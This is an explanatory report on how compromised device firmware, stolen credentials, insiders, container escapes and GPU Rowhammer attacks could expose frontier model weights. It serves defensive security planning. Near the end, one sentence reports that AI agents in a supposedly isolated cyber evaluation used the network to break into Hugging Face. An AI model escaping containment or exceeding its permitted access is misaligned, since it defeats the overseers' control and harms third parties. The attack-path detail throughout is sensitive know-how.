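# How much device firmware compromise matters for protecting frontier model weights

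## What is device firmware, and where do model weights pass through it?

Firmware is software that runs on a device's own processors, below the host computer's operating system. An AI server contains a lot of firmware. It runs on the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the computation, the card that links the server to the network, and a small management computer on the main board. Manufacturers write most of this code and ship it as binary files, so the company that owns the machines can rarely inspect it.

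The code matters to AI developers because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, pass through these devices whenever it runs, and a thief might take them there. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids those expenses and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's restrictions and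 monitoring do not apply to the copy.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice. But a two-terabyte model could now fit in the GPU memory of one server, although no single GPU could hold it. *Secure AI*, from the server maker Supermicro, lists a machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs of 288 gigabytes each, about 2.3 terabytes in total.

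### The parts of an AI server

The host is the server's main processor with its memory and operating system. Its first relevant firmware is UEFI, the start-up code that replaced BIOS. At boot, UEFI fetches the program that will load the operating system, checks that program's signature against certificates stored on the motherboard, and halts if the check fails (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Motherboard vendors vouch for UEFI and for the management computer's code. The main processor also runs firmware and microcode from its maker, usually Intel or AMD.

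A GPU contains several small management processors beside the units that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA has published little about them, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) infers their roles on the H100 by comparing intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and the chip with NVIDIA's patents. A Foundation Security Processor starts early and verifies the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) then initialises the GPU and manages its resources. Another processor, SEC2, decrypts and verifies incoming data and appears to produce the GPU's signed report on its own state. Copy engines move data in and out and have their own encryption hardware. NVIDIA signs the firmware for these components and keeps most of it closed.

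Part of that firmware is stored outside the GPU. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual, the GSP's code is installed with the driver as files on the host's disk, and GPUs from the Turing generation onwards use it by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA explaining that its driver has two halves, one on the host and one on the GSP. Nouveau, an open-source driver, can load the same binaries, so a lab that chose an open driver would still run closed code on the GPU. Because the files are on the host, an administrator there could replace them, but the GPU's signature check makes a tampered file useless.

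A network interface card (NIC) connects the server to the network and runs firmware from the card's maker. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, and it handles networking, storage and isolation for the server. Weights can pass through either device on their way into the server.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that lets technicians administer the server remotely, even when it is off. It has its own memory and network interface. A technician who logs in to it gets the equivalent of a screen and keyboard attached to the host. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the technician can also update UEFI and GPU firmware. They say the effects could be "catastrophic" if an attacker gained this access.

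### Signing keys, roots of trust and attestation

Secure boot is how a device tells its maker's firmware from anyone else's. The maker signs each release with a secret signing key, and the device loads only code with a valid signature. The code that checks signatures must itself be checked, so the chain of checks has to start somewhere. It starts at the root of trust, which is the hardware and first code that the device relies on to check everything it loads afterwards.

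According to an NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues, an H100's firmware is verified in stages. If the server has an external security controller, made by Microchip, both that controller and the GPU's unchangeable boot code verify the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. That processor verifies the GSP's first code, which verifies the rest of the GSP's firmware. SEC2 comes last, but how the GSP hands over to it is not visible from outside the chip.

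Secure boot lets a device check its own firmware, but it gives a remote lab no evidence of what the device is running. Attestation provides that evidence in a signed statement of the device's firmware and settings, which a remote party checks. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU combines this secret with fingerprints of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. The verifier first checks a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA and uses an NVIDIA service to confirm that they are all still valid. It then obtains the report, which holds 64 records containing fingerprints of firmware and configuration, and fails the GPU if any of them doesn't match the reference values from another NVIDIA service.

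A pass therefore means the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA recognises. The fingerprints cannot show whether that firmware contains an exploitable bug.

Confidential computing builds on attestation. It combines hardware isolation with encryption to hide data from the host's administrator and operating system, even while programs are using it. On the host, features such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer whose memory the processor encrypts. NVIDIA extended the scheme to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. AI developers have begun to take an interest. When Anthropic presented *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), its paper with Pattern Labs, it gave weight security as one of two main reasons for running models this way.

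### The path of the weights

The table follows the weights from storage to the GPU, assuming a lab that encrypts them in storage and on the network.

| Stage | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted. Drive firmware handles ciphertext. | The same, and the key reaches the server only after attestation. |
| Network | Encrypted. NIC firmware handles ciphertext; a DPU sees plaintext if it does the decrypting. | Encrypted until the confidential virtual machine decrypts. NIC and DPU see ciphertext. |
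| Host memory | Plaintext. In reach of UEFI, and of NIC, DPU or GPU firmware where the host grants memory access. | Encrypted outside the processor chip. The processor's own firmware remains trusted. |
| Link from host to GPU | Plaintext. In reach of the host and GPU firmware. | Encrypted. GPU firmware takes part in setting up the keys. |
| GPU memory | Plaintext. In reach of GPU firmware and the host. | Readable by the GPU's own engines; the GPU blocks the host. |
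| Links between GPUs | Plaintext. | Plaintext in eight-GPU Hopper servers, encrypted on Blackwell. |

The first two rows depend on the lab's own encryption practices. RAND's second security level includes encrypted transport and encrypted storage, with all keys in a key management system. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the developer encrypts and signs the weights before publishing them and they stay unreadable until they reach an attested environment. Exposure also depends on where the weights are decrypted. If software on the host decrypts them, a compromised NIC handles only ciphertext, but if the operator has moved encryption to the DPU to reduce the host's workload, the DPU holds both the key and the plaintext.

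Weights in host memory are readable unless the lab uses confidential computing. Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI developer's account of its own service, says that without it the infrastructure provider can read anything in that memory. Network cards, disks and GPUs also commonly read and write host memory directly, without involving the processor, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits each device to the addresses the host has assigned it, so the weights' exposure to a device depends on how the host has set those limits.

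Confidential computing prevents this by treating devices as untrusted. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's (VM's) private memory with a key unique to that VM, and devices can access only separate, shared pages. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes releasing model decryption keys to the VM only after the host and GPU have both passed attestation.

The weights go from the host to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read this traffic in ordinary mode. In confidential mode, the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The encryption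 keys come from a secret that the driver and the GSP agree on at start-up. The link's protection therefore depends on the GSP's firmware being sound.

There is less evidence for this stage than NVIDIA's diagrams suggest. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of data path between host and GPU. On the paths they could observe, most bulk data was encrypted, but some information about commands and timing leaked. Model weights normally travel by the path that belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The researchers marked both secrecy and integrity on that path as unknown because the software that manages it is closed. NVIDIA's stated design encrypts the weights in transit, and the rest of the system makes this a reasonable inference, but these outside researchers did not confirm it.

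The weights must be in plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to compute with them. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read that memory and the GPU's control registers over PCIe. Confidential mode restricts this access with a firewall. When Gu and colleagues scanned the register space of an H100 from the host, 7.94% of the fields returned values in ordinary mode and 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. They could not determine what those 1,042 fields do because NVIDIA does not document them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode also blocks the BMC from the paths that lead to a customer's data.

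A large model occupies several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. On eight-GPU Hopper servers this traffic is unencrypted even in confidential mode, but Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 does not encrypt its memory chips and that Blackwell's B100 does. NVIDIA's white paper describes only the link encryption. Memory encryption would stop someone who taps the chips, but would do little against GPU firmware that can direct the engines holding the keys. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that its later Vera Rubin system protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors as a single domain.

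So confidential computing reduces the amount of firmware that has to be trusted with plaintext weights. By design, the firmware of drives, NICs, DPUs and the BMC no longer needs that trust, but the firmware of the host processor and the GPU still does. How well the design withstands attack is a separate question about defences. Confidential computing also protects weights only on hardware that supports it. elsiejang1's newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a weak source on this point, reports that Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, do not yet support it, and that labs now spread their models over chips from several makers, each with a different security architecture.

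### Attackers and security levels

Whether an attacker would target firmware depends on who the attacker is. RAND sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by how much they can spend. Each level includes the capacities of the levels below it. The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
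| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
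| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Most capable states, on their top priorities |

OC3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems, and RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. OC4 attackers also have advantages that money alone can't buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

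Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories. A system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The report recommends measures for each level as a starting point for security teams, not as a formal standard.

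The budgets exclude what an attacker already owns. The definitions from OC2 upwards allow for existing infrastructure, and RAND warns that one more attack can cost a state far less than developing the technique did, because states maintain their tools and reuse them many times. The same would apply to a firmware exploit built for an earlier target. It could add almost nothing to the cost of an operation against an AI lab, even if it had cost millions to develop.

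## What would control of device firmware give a thief?

Even a cheap firmware exploit is worth using only if it gives a thief something that easier methods don't. How much it gives them depends on the device and on how they took control of its firmware.

### Three ways to control firmware

Exploited firmware is the vendor's genuine code with a bug that an attacker uses while it runs. The attacker needs a way to send the device input that triggers the bug. For a GPU, that usually means already having code on the host, because the GSP communicates only with the driver there. For a NIC, crafted network traffic might be enough, and for a BMC, a connection to the management network might be. Secure boot and attestation don't help much, because they check the code that the device loads, not what an attacker does to its memory afterwards. A reset brings back the original code, so the thief has to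 attack again after each restart unless they also find somewhere to store their changes.

Altered firmware is code that an attacker has changed but the device still accepts. If the device checks signatures, the attacker needs a stolen signing key or a flaw in the check. The firmware-security company Eclypsium notes that some BMCs don't check signatures at all. The attacker also needs a way to install the new image, such as administrator rights on the host, access to the BMC, or physical access to the device. Once installed, the altered firmware usually survives a restart.

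Attestation is harder for altered firmware to pass than secure boot. A thief who has stolen only the firmware signing key could make a GPU load their image, but the image's fingerprint would not match NVIDIA's reference values, which Gu and colleagues describe as coming in separate files with their own certificates. The thief would also have to forge those files or compromise the component that takes the fingerprints. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student research report, points out that attestation requires a private key inside the chip, and that anyone who extracts this key can forge the reports. Secure boot avoids this weakness because it needs only a public key on the device, which must be protected from overwriting but does not have to be secret.

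Malicious vendor firmware is firmware that carries the vendor's valid signature but has been made harmful by an insider, an intruder or a government order at the vendor. The attacker needs access to the vendor but not to the lab, which installs the code as a routine update. The firmware passes secure boot, and it also passes attestation if the vendor publishes matching reference values, as it would for any release. But the same release normally goes to many customers, any of whom might notice something odd, so the attacker would want a way to target one lab. They would also need a way to communicate with the code once it was running there.

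### What each device could reach

GPU firmware is the closest to the plaintext weights. In confidential mode, the GSP routinely reads protected memory. Gu and colleagues observed that when the driver asks for data, the GSP encrypts it and copies it from GPU memory into the buffer shared with the host. An attacker who controlled the GSP's firmware could presumably read the same data. They would also hold the secret used to derive the link's encryption keys, but would not automatically get the GPU's permanent identity key, which only SEC2 can use.

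One GPU holds only part of a large model, so a thief who compromised one would also have to compromise its neighbours or use it to read their memory. Reading their memory is plausible on ordinary servers. According to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, the company's software for communication between GPUs lets them access each other's memory directly where possible, typically over NVLink.

A GPU can also read as much host memory as the IOMMU permits, which may be a lot on AI servers. In the same document, NVIDIA tells operators of bare-metal servers (those without virtual machines) to disable a PCIe feature that routes traffic between devices through the main processor. On some systems, this requires switching off I/O virtualisation, and the IOMMU with it. For servers that keep the IOMMU on, NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems* recommends "passthrough" mode, in which Linux generally lets the devices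 it manages use physical memory addresses directly. Both recommendations are meant to improve performance. A frontier lab may configure its servers differently, but if it follows them, it removes most of the barrier between a compromised card and the host's memory.

Whether malicious changes to a GPU survive a reinstalled operating system depends on where they are. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so a clean installation replaces it. The GPU's start-up code is in flash memory on the card, and an altered image there would remain. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats* (Huq, Lin and colleagues, published by the security company Trend Micro) rates GPU rootkits, malware that hides on the GPU, as unlikely but high in impact, partly because they could persist and evade detection. This rating is a vendor's judgement, and the survey gives no measured rate to support it. A GPU normally has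 no connection to the outside network, so a thief who controls one still needs the host or a network card to send the weights out.

If the lab encrypts its traffic, a network card's access to memory matters more than the data passing through it. In *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested what a hostile network card could do with the IOMMU on. They built a programmable device that behaved like a working card, so that the operating system would share memory with it as usual. On macOS, FreeBSD and Linux, they read private data, including unencrypted VPN traffic, and took control of the machine within seconds.

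The attacks relied partly on gaps in how operating systems use the IOMMU. It grants access in 4-kilobyte pages, so a page that holds a network packet may also hold private data. The system may also leave a page open to the device after reusing that memory for something else. Operating-system makers have since changed their products. Watson (2025), one of the original researchers, lists security updates, design changes and a revision of the USB 4 standard among the results in lecture slides also titled *Thunderclap*. The particular attacks may therefore fail on a current server. The underlying problem remains because drivers have to share memory with devices, and many drivers were written on the assumption that the device could be trusted.

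In AI clusters, network cards can exchange data directly with GPU memory, without passing it through the host. Training and inference across several servers rely on this for speed. On a server without confidential computing, compromised network card firmware might be able to copy weights from any GPU memory that software has opened to the card. It could also alter or redirect traffic and send packets that the host's operating system never records. Altered firmware in the card's own flash memory would survive a reinstallation of the host. The thief would still need to get the weights off the premises, and a card on the internal network between GPUs may have no route out. Switches and firewalls outside the server can also record or block what any card sends.

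A DPU can do what a NIC does and often more, depending on its settings. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021) describes two modes of NVIDIA's card. In one, the host and the card share a network connection as separate machines. In the other, all the host's traffic goes through the card's processors, so a thief who controlled the card could monitor and redirect everything the host sends.

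The DPU may also hold encryption keys. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses its own equivalent, the Nitro Card, and says the keys for customers' networks and disks exist in plaintext only in the card's protected memory. This keeps them from a thief on the host, but a thief who controls the card could use them to decrypt the disks and the traffic. Weights the lab had already encrypted itself would stay unreadable. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) reports poor isolation between the functions that run on commercial cards of this kind, so compromised code in one function could endanger the others. Reinstalling the host's operating system leaves the DPU unchanged, because the DPU runs its own. Since it is already on the network, the DPU is also the best placed of the four devices to send data out.

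The BMC can take over the host, although it neither computes with the weights nor carries them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers demonstrated this on BMC firmware common in data centres. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote screen and keyboard to change the host's start-up settings and got a command shell without a host password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but they confirmed that the BMC could also turn it off by writing to the host's flash memory. Start-up settings take effect when the host restarts, so an alert operator might notice an unexplained restart.

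Eclypsium goes further and says that a BMC has continual access to the host's files and memory. Altered BMC firmware survives reinstallation of the host's operating system because it is stored separately. A thief can send weights out through the BMC's own network port, though that port is usually slow and a careful operator keeps it on an isolated management network. The thief may also be able to use the BMC to reconfigure the host's network connection and send weights through that.

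### Why firmware may add little

On an ordinary server, most of these powers are redundant for a thief who already controls the host, because they can already access both host memory and GPU memory. They can also usually decrypt the files by requesting the key as the server does.

Many routes into the firmware also begin on the host. Installing an altered image usually requires administrator rights, and sending hostile commands to the GSP requires control of the driver. *Packet Chasing* (2019) mentions work in which Zhu and colleagues used a GPU's microcode to gain full access to the host's physical memory, but they first had to compromise the GPU driver on that host. An attacker who had compromised the driver on an inference server could normally copy the weights without attacking the firmware. Attacking the firmware would also increase the risk of detection, because a bad image can permanently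 disable a device and a failed server attracts attention.

Control of firmware still offers persistence and concealment. Persistence matters less here than in ordinary espionage, because a thief who has copied the weights does not need to return. It matters more if the copying takes weeks or the thief also wants the next model. Concealment also matters during slow copying. RAND's third security level includes frequent comparisons of systems with a known good configuration, but an implant in a NIC could escape a comparison that covers only the host's disk. If the check relies on the card to report which firmware it is running, altered firmware can send a false report, unless separate hardware takes the measurement.

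This argument is right for most thefts from ordinary servers. But it holds only if control of the host is enough to get the weights and the thief has to go through the host to reach the firmware. One or the other of these conditions fails in four situations.

### Where firmware adds more

Confidential computing is the clearest case where control of firmware would help a thief, because a thief who controls only the host gets ciphertext. To get the weights, they have to attack something inside the protected boundary, which includes the GPU firmware. Exploited firmware and malicious vendor firmware are the main concern, since both can pass attestation. Altered firmware would generally fail, which protects the weights if the lab withholds its decryption keys until the GPU has passed.

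The host can still interfere with messages to the GPU. Gu and colleagues intercepted commands passing between the driver and the GSP, and decoded 1,588 command types. The contents were encrypted, but most of the information around them was readable, and a hostile host could change some of it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers did not show that this leads to control of the GSP, but it gives an attacker on the host a possible starting point.

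Even with confidential computing, a thief can get the weights without compromising GPU firmware. The confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so breaking into the virtual machine is sufficient. An ordinary bug in the software that serves the model might be enough to do that. Researchers have also found a series of flaws in the Intel and AMD features that isolate these machines. Confidential computing therefore makes GPU firmware, which would otherwise be redundant, one of a few remaining ways to reach plaintext weights. It makes NIC, DPU and BMC firmware less useful to a thief, who could use it mainly to move data out or attack the host.

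A device compromised before delivery gives a thief a foothold inside the lab without a break-in. Markettos and colleagues give the example of a network card that acquires data-stealing code in the factory or on the way to the customer. Unlike someone inside the vendor, someone who intercepts a shipment still needs a signing key or a flawed signature check. Ruiloba Portilla describes a server that won't start until the customer enters a secret shared with the manufacturer, which protects against tampering in transit but not against tampering by the manufacturer.

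Unlike most thieves, one who compromises a device before it is installed starts with a foothold but may know nothing about the system around it. They can't be sure which server the device will end up in, or whether that server will ever run the model they want. The implant has to recognise the weights unaided or receive instructions, and a compromised NIC or DPU is much better at that than a GPU. But a developer with many users runs copies of the same model on many servers, so a single well-placed card may be enough.

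Servers that pass from one tenant to the next create a similar opening. A customer who rents a bare-metal server has full control of the host and may be able to change its firmware. They might then keep control of the firmware after the rental ends. Eclypsium tested this on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and published the result in 2019. Its researchers rented a server, changed a single bit in a comment in the BMC firmware, and added an administrator account. They returned the server and rented more until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial number. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account, but the changed bit was still there and the BMC's main password was the same.

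IBM rated the problem as low in severity, while Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, scored it 9.3 out of 10. For the theft of frontier weights, IBM's rating is probably closer, because a thief would have to rent a machine that later goes to the right lab, and large labs tend to rent whole clusters for long periods. But a long rental doesn't guarantee that every machine has had only one user, because the provider may replace a failed server with one that another customer has used. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an outside rating of AI clouds, describes repaired machines at the cloud company CoreWeave waiting in a queue to join a cluster. The risk also depends on whether the provider rewrites the firmware between tenants, and IBM announced changes when Eclypsium published its findings.

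In the fourth situation, the DPU or BMC itself separates the host from everything else. A conventional cloud uses a hypervisor on the host to separate customers. On a bare-metal server the customer controls the whole host, so the provider has to enforce separation from somewhere the customer can't reach. CoreWeave runs its isolation software on a BlueField DPU in every server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a comparable separation between the host and cards with purpose-built firmware. *SADRA* (2026) explains that this arrangement is meant to let the host submit requests without letting it change the rules or bypass the checks.

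If the design works, a thief who controls one host, perhaps by renting it, gets no access to a lab's machines on the same network. Control of the DPU could provide that access, and could also remove limits on what the lab's own servers may send out. The BMC can be part of this boundary too. AWS's *Passive communications design* says that on bare-metal servers the Nitro Controller manages the main board through a private connection to the BMC. The boundary matters even to a lab that rents an entire data centre, because tenants want to separate groups of their own users, including interns and outside partners, as SemiAnalysis points out.

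Newer designs give the DPU more to control. With BlueField Astra, NVIDIA also has it control the cards on the network between GPUs, so that tenants can't alter the policies there. This helps against a hostile tenant, but it also gives anyone who compromises the DPU's firmware control of both networks.

### One theft, with and without firmware

Suppose a lab runs a model on a server with eight GPUs. A thief steals an engineer's credentials, logs in, and uses an unpatched bug to become administrator of the host. The table compares three versions of the theft. The version with NIC firmware assumes a flaw in the card's signature check, and the version with GPU firmware assumes a bug in the GSP's code.

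| Stage | Ordinary server, no firmware step | Ordinary server, altered NIC firmware | Confidential computing, exploited GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra requirement | None | A working attack on that model of card | A working attack on that version of the GSP's code |
| Reading the weights | From the host's memory or the GPUs | The same | From protected GPU memory, on all eight GPUs |
| Sending them out | Through the host, where monitoring software may record it | Through the card, out of the host's view | Through the host |
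| Network monitoring outside the server | Can detect the transfer | Can detect the transfer | Can detect the transfer |
| After the lab reinstalls the host | The thief has to break in again | The implant remains | The thief has to break in again and repeat the exploit |

On the ordinary server, compromising the NIC's firmware doesn't give the thief access to any more weights, but it hides the transfer from software on the host and keeps a foothold on the server after a clean-up. If the thief can finish copying before anyone notices, these advantages matter little, and it is better to skip the firmware and keep the theft simple. If the copying has to be slow, or the lab reinstalls its servers often, the implant could determine whether the thief gets a complete copy.

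On the confidential server, a thief with the same credentials and the same bug gets only ciphertext. Without a firmware exploit, they would have to break into the confidential virtual machine or trick the lab into releasing its keys. With the GPU exploit, they get the plaintext and can send it out through the host, which they already control.

All three versions still require moving terabytes across the lab's network. If a DPU limits outgoing traffic, a thief who controls the host would also need to compromise the DPU to lift the limit. Compromising the DPU would still not disable a limit or an alarm in a separate device further along the route.

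## How can weights be stolen without attacking firmware?

A thief with administrator rights on an ordinary server can read the weights, so their security depends partly on how hard those rights are to get. Some thieves won't need administrator rights, because they can log in as someone with permission to read the files, use their own access as lab employees, or find a poorly guarded copy.

### Stolen and exposed credentials

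A thief can log in using the credentials of an employee with access to the weights, find where they are stored, and download them. Encryption in storage doesn't prevent this, because the key management system decrypts the files for any account with permission to use them. Few accounts should have this permission, so a thief who starts with an ordinary login has to search the lab's code, messages and configuration files for credentials with more access, and may have to do this several times.

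An attacker can get the first login for very little money. Criminals sell passwords that malware has collected from infected computers, and fake login pages still fool some employees. The later steps take more skill and give the lab more chances to notice the attack. One professional with a few weeks, RAND's OC2, could plausibly carry out every step against a lab with loose permissions. It would be much harder to steal weights from a lab that requires a physical security key for every login and lets only a handful of accounts read the weights.

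In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities whose release Anthropic had closely restricted. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a group member who works for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up. The Next Web reports that they apparently guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, and that they had access on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, and Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote two days later that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

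The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get its weights. A login to an evaluation service lets someone send prompts and read answers, but the weight files are behind other permissions. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased models, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Still, the break-in seems to have required only one contractor's login and a good guess, without malware or a software exploit. The lab's security team had limited control over where it happened.

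Some credentials give an attacker much more access than a single user's login. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key it had obtained to forge login tokens, the small files that prove to a service who a user is. Microsoft had intended the key only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in its checks, its business email service also accepted the forged tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated, reported in 2024 that the group had broken into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion in its own logs. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

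The group was after email, but a similar key at an AI lab would let a thief pose as any employee or program with permission to read the weights, and the request would look genuine. Forging logins this way is probably beyond a lone criminal. The state group chose this method even though it presumably could have used something more exotic. Firmware-signing keys are a similar target, and the intruders who broke into NVIDIA in 2022 took code-signing certificates.

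### Insiders

An insider may already have permission to read the weights, because people who train a model or keep it running often need it. The insider would still have to copy the files to somewhere they control and get them out of the company. This takes little skill beyond what the job requires, and it needn't take much money unless an outside party has to pay the insider or place one in the company.

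The best-documented case of insider theft at a leading AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to his indictment, he spent about a year copying text from Google's internal files into the notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading them to a personal cloud account. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) says the documents concerned AI chip technology and that he wanted them to build a start-up in China. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

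The charges concerned documents about Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them together, and a network card that Google had designed for its AI clusters, not model weights. Such documents would also help someone plan an attack on the firmware of those devices, so an insider's theft could be the first stage of a more technical theft.

Ding's method wouldn't work for weights. Thousands of pages of text make a small upload, but a two-terabyte model is far too large to paste into a notes application. Sending it over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, and an upload of that size to a personal account should set off an alarm at a lab that monitors for large transfers. An insider who moves model files as part of their job could hide the theft more easily, and one who can carry a storage drive out of the building doesn't need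 the network.

An insider who can read the weights has no reason to attack firmware. A data-centre technician might, because they handle the servers and may have a login for the BMCs, but may have no account on the lab's systems. Compromising firmware could be their most direct way to reach the weights.

### Software bugs

A thief without a useful login can exploit software bugs instead. They need a starting point, such as a public service that accepts their input or a server where they can run a program. From there, they exploit one or more bugs until they have administrator rights on a host that holds the weights. The bugs might be in the software that serves the model, the operating system, or the tools that run programs on GPUs.

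One of those tools is NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. Many AI cloud services rely on it. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The host keeps containers apart, but they share its operating system, so they use fewer resources than virtual machines and are less isolated.

In 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found a way out of these containers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-23266. When a container starts, the toolkit runs small set-up programs on the host with administrator rights. These programs also picked up settings from the container that its author controlled, and one setting could make them load code from inside the container. That code then ran as administrator on the host. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that an attacker needed only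 a three-line build file and a malicious library.

Wiz gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), listed information disclosure among the possible consequences. On a shared cloud server, that information could include another customer's model. In the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 18 July 2025 listed no exploitation. As far as is publicly known, researchers demonstrated the attack, but nobody used it to steal a model.

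*Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, a news story reposted on a forum by Brownie2019, says that Wiz's researchers earned $30,000 for the exploit at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin. The prize is only a rough guide to the exploit's price, since a criminal or a government might have paid more. But $30,000 is only three times RAND's budget for an OC2 attacker and a small fraction of its budget for OC3. Once Wiz had published the details, the exploit cost almost nothing to use on any unpatched server.

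A frontier lab that rents whole clusters doesn't share its servers with other customers, so a thief couldn't rent a container on the same server as the lab's model. They would first need permission to start a container inside the lab's cluster, perhaps through an engineer's stolen account. They could then use the bug to turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's.

The attacker can be an AI. The evaluation organisation METR reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly isolated cyber evaluation used the network to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

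### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Since 2025, researchers have also shown that an ordinary program can take control of some GPUs by exploiting a physical weakness in their memory. These Rowhammer attacks give a thief much of what they would want from GPU firmware without changing it.

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. The program never accesses those neighbouring rows, so the rules on which memory it may use don't prevent this. Researchers found the problem in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. Attackers then learned to evade these circuits by also reading several decoy rows.

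*GPUHammer* (2025) applied the Rowhammer attack to NVIDIA GPUs. It reported eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080. Bit flips in a model's weights can ruin its accuracy, but they don't let an attacker read the weights.

A bit flip in a page table is far more useful to an attacker. Page tables are stored in GPU memory and tell the GPU what physical memory each program may use. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program with no special rights can corrupt one. The program first uses up memory in a pattern that makes the driver put one of the program's own page tables next to rows it can hammer. It then flips a bit in an address in that table, so that the entry points to a second page table instead of ordinary data. The program can then edit its own page table to give itself access to all of the GPU's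 memory.

The researchers tested this on seven- and eight-billion-parameter language models that another process was running on the same GPU. Copying about 16 gigabytes of weights took around a minute and a half. They compared statistics from the copies with those of known models and identified each copy's model family.

The corrupted page table can also point to the host's memory. If the IOMMU is off, the program can reach all of it. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that this took 63 seconds on average. Finding a suitable bit beforehand takes longer. The vulnerable cards in the study yielded fewer than five flips an hour on average, and by the study's lower estimate, about one in twenty flips would be usable.

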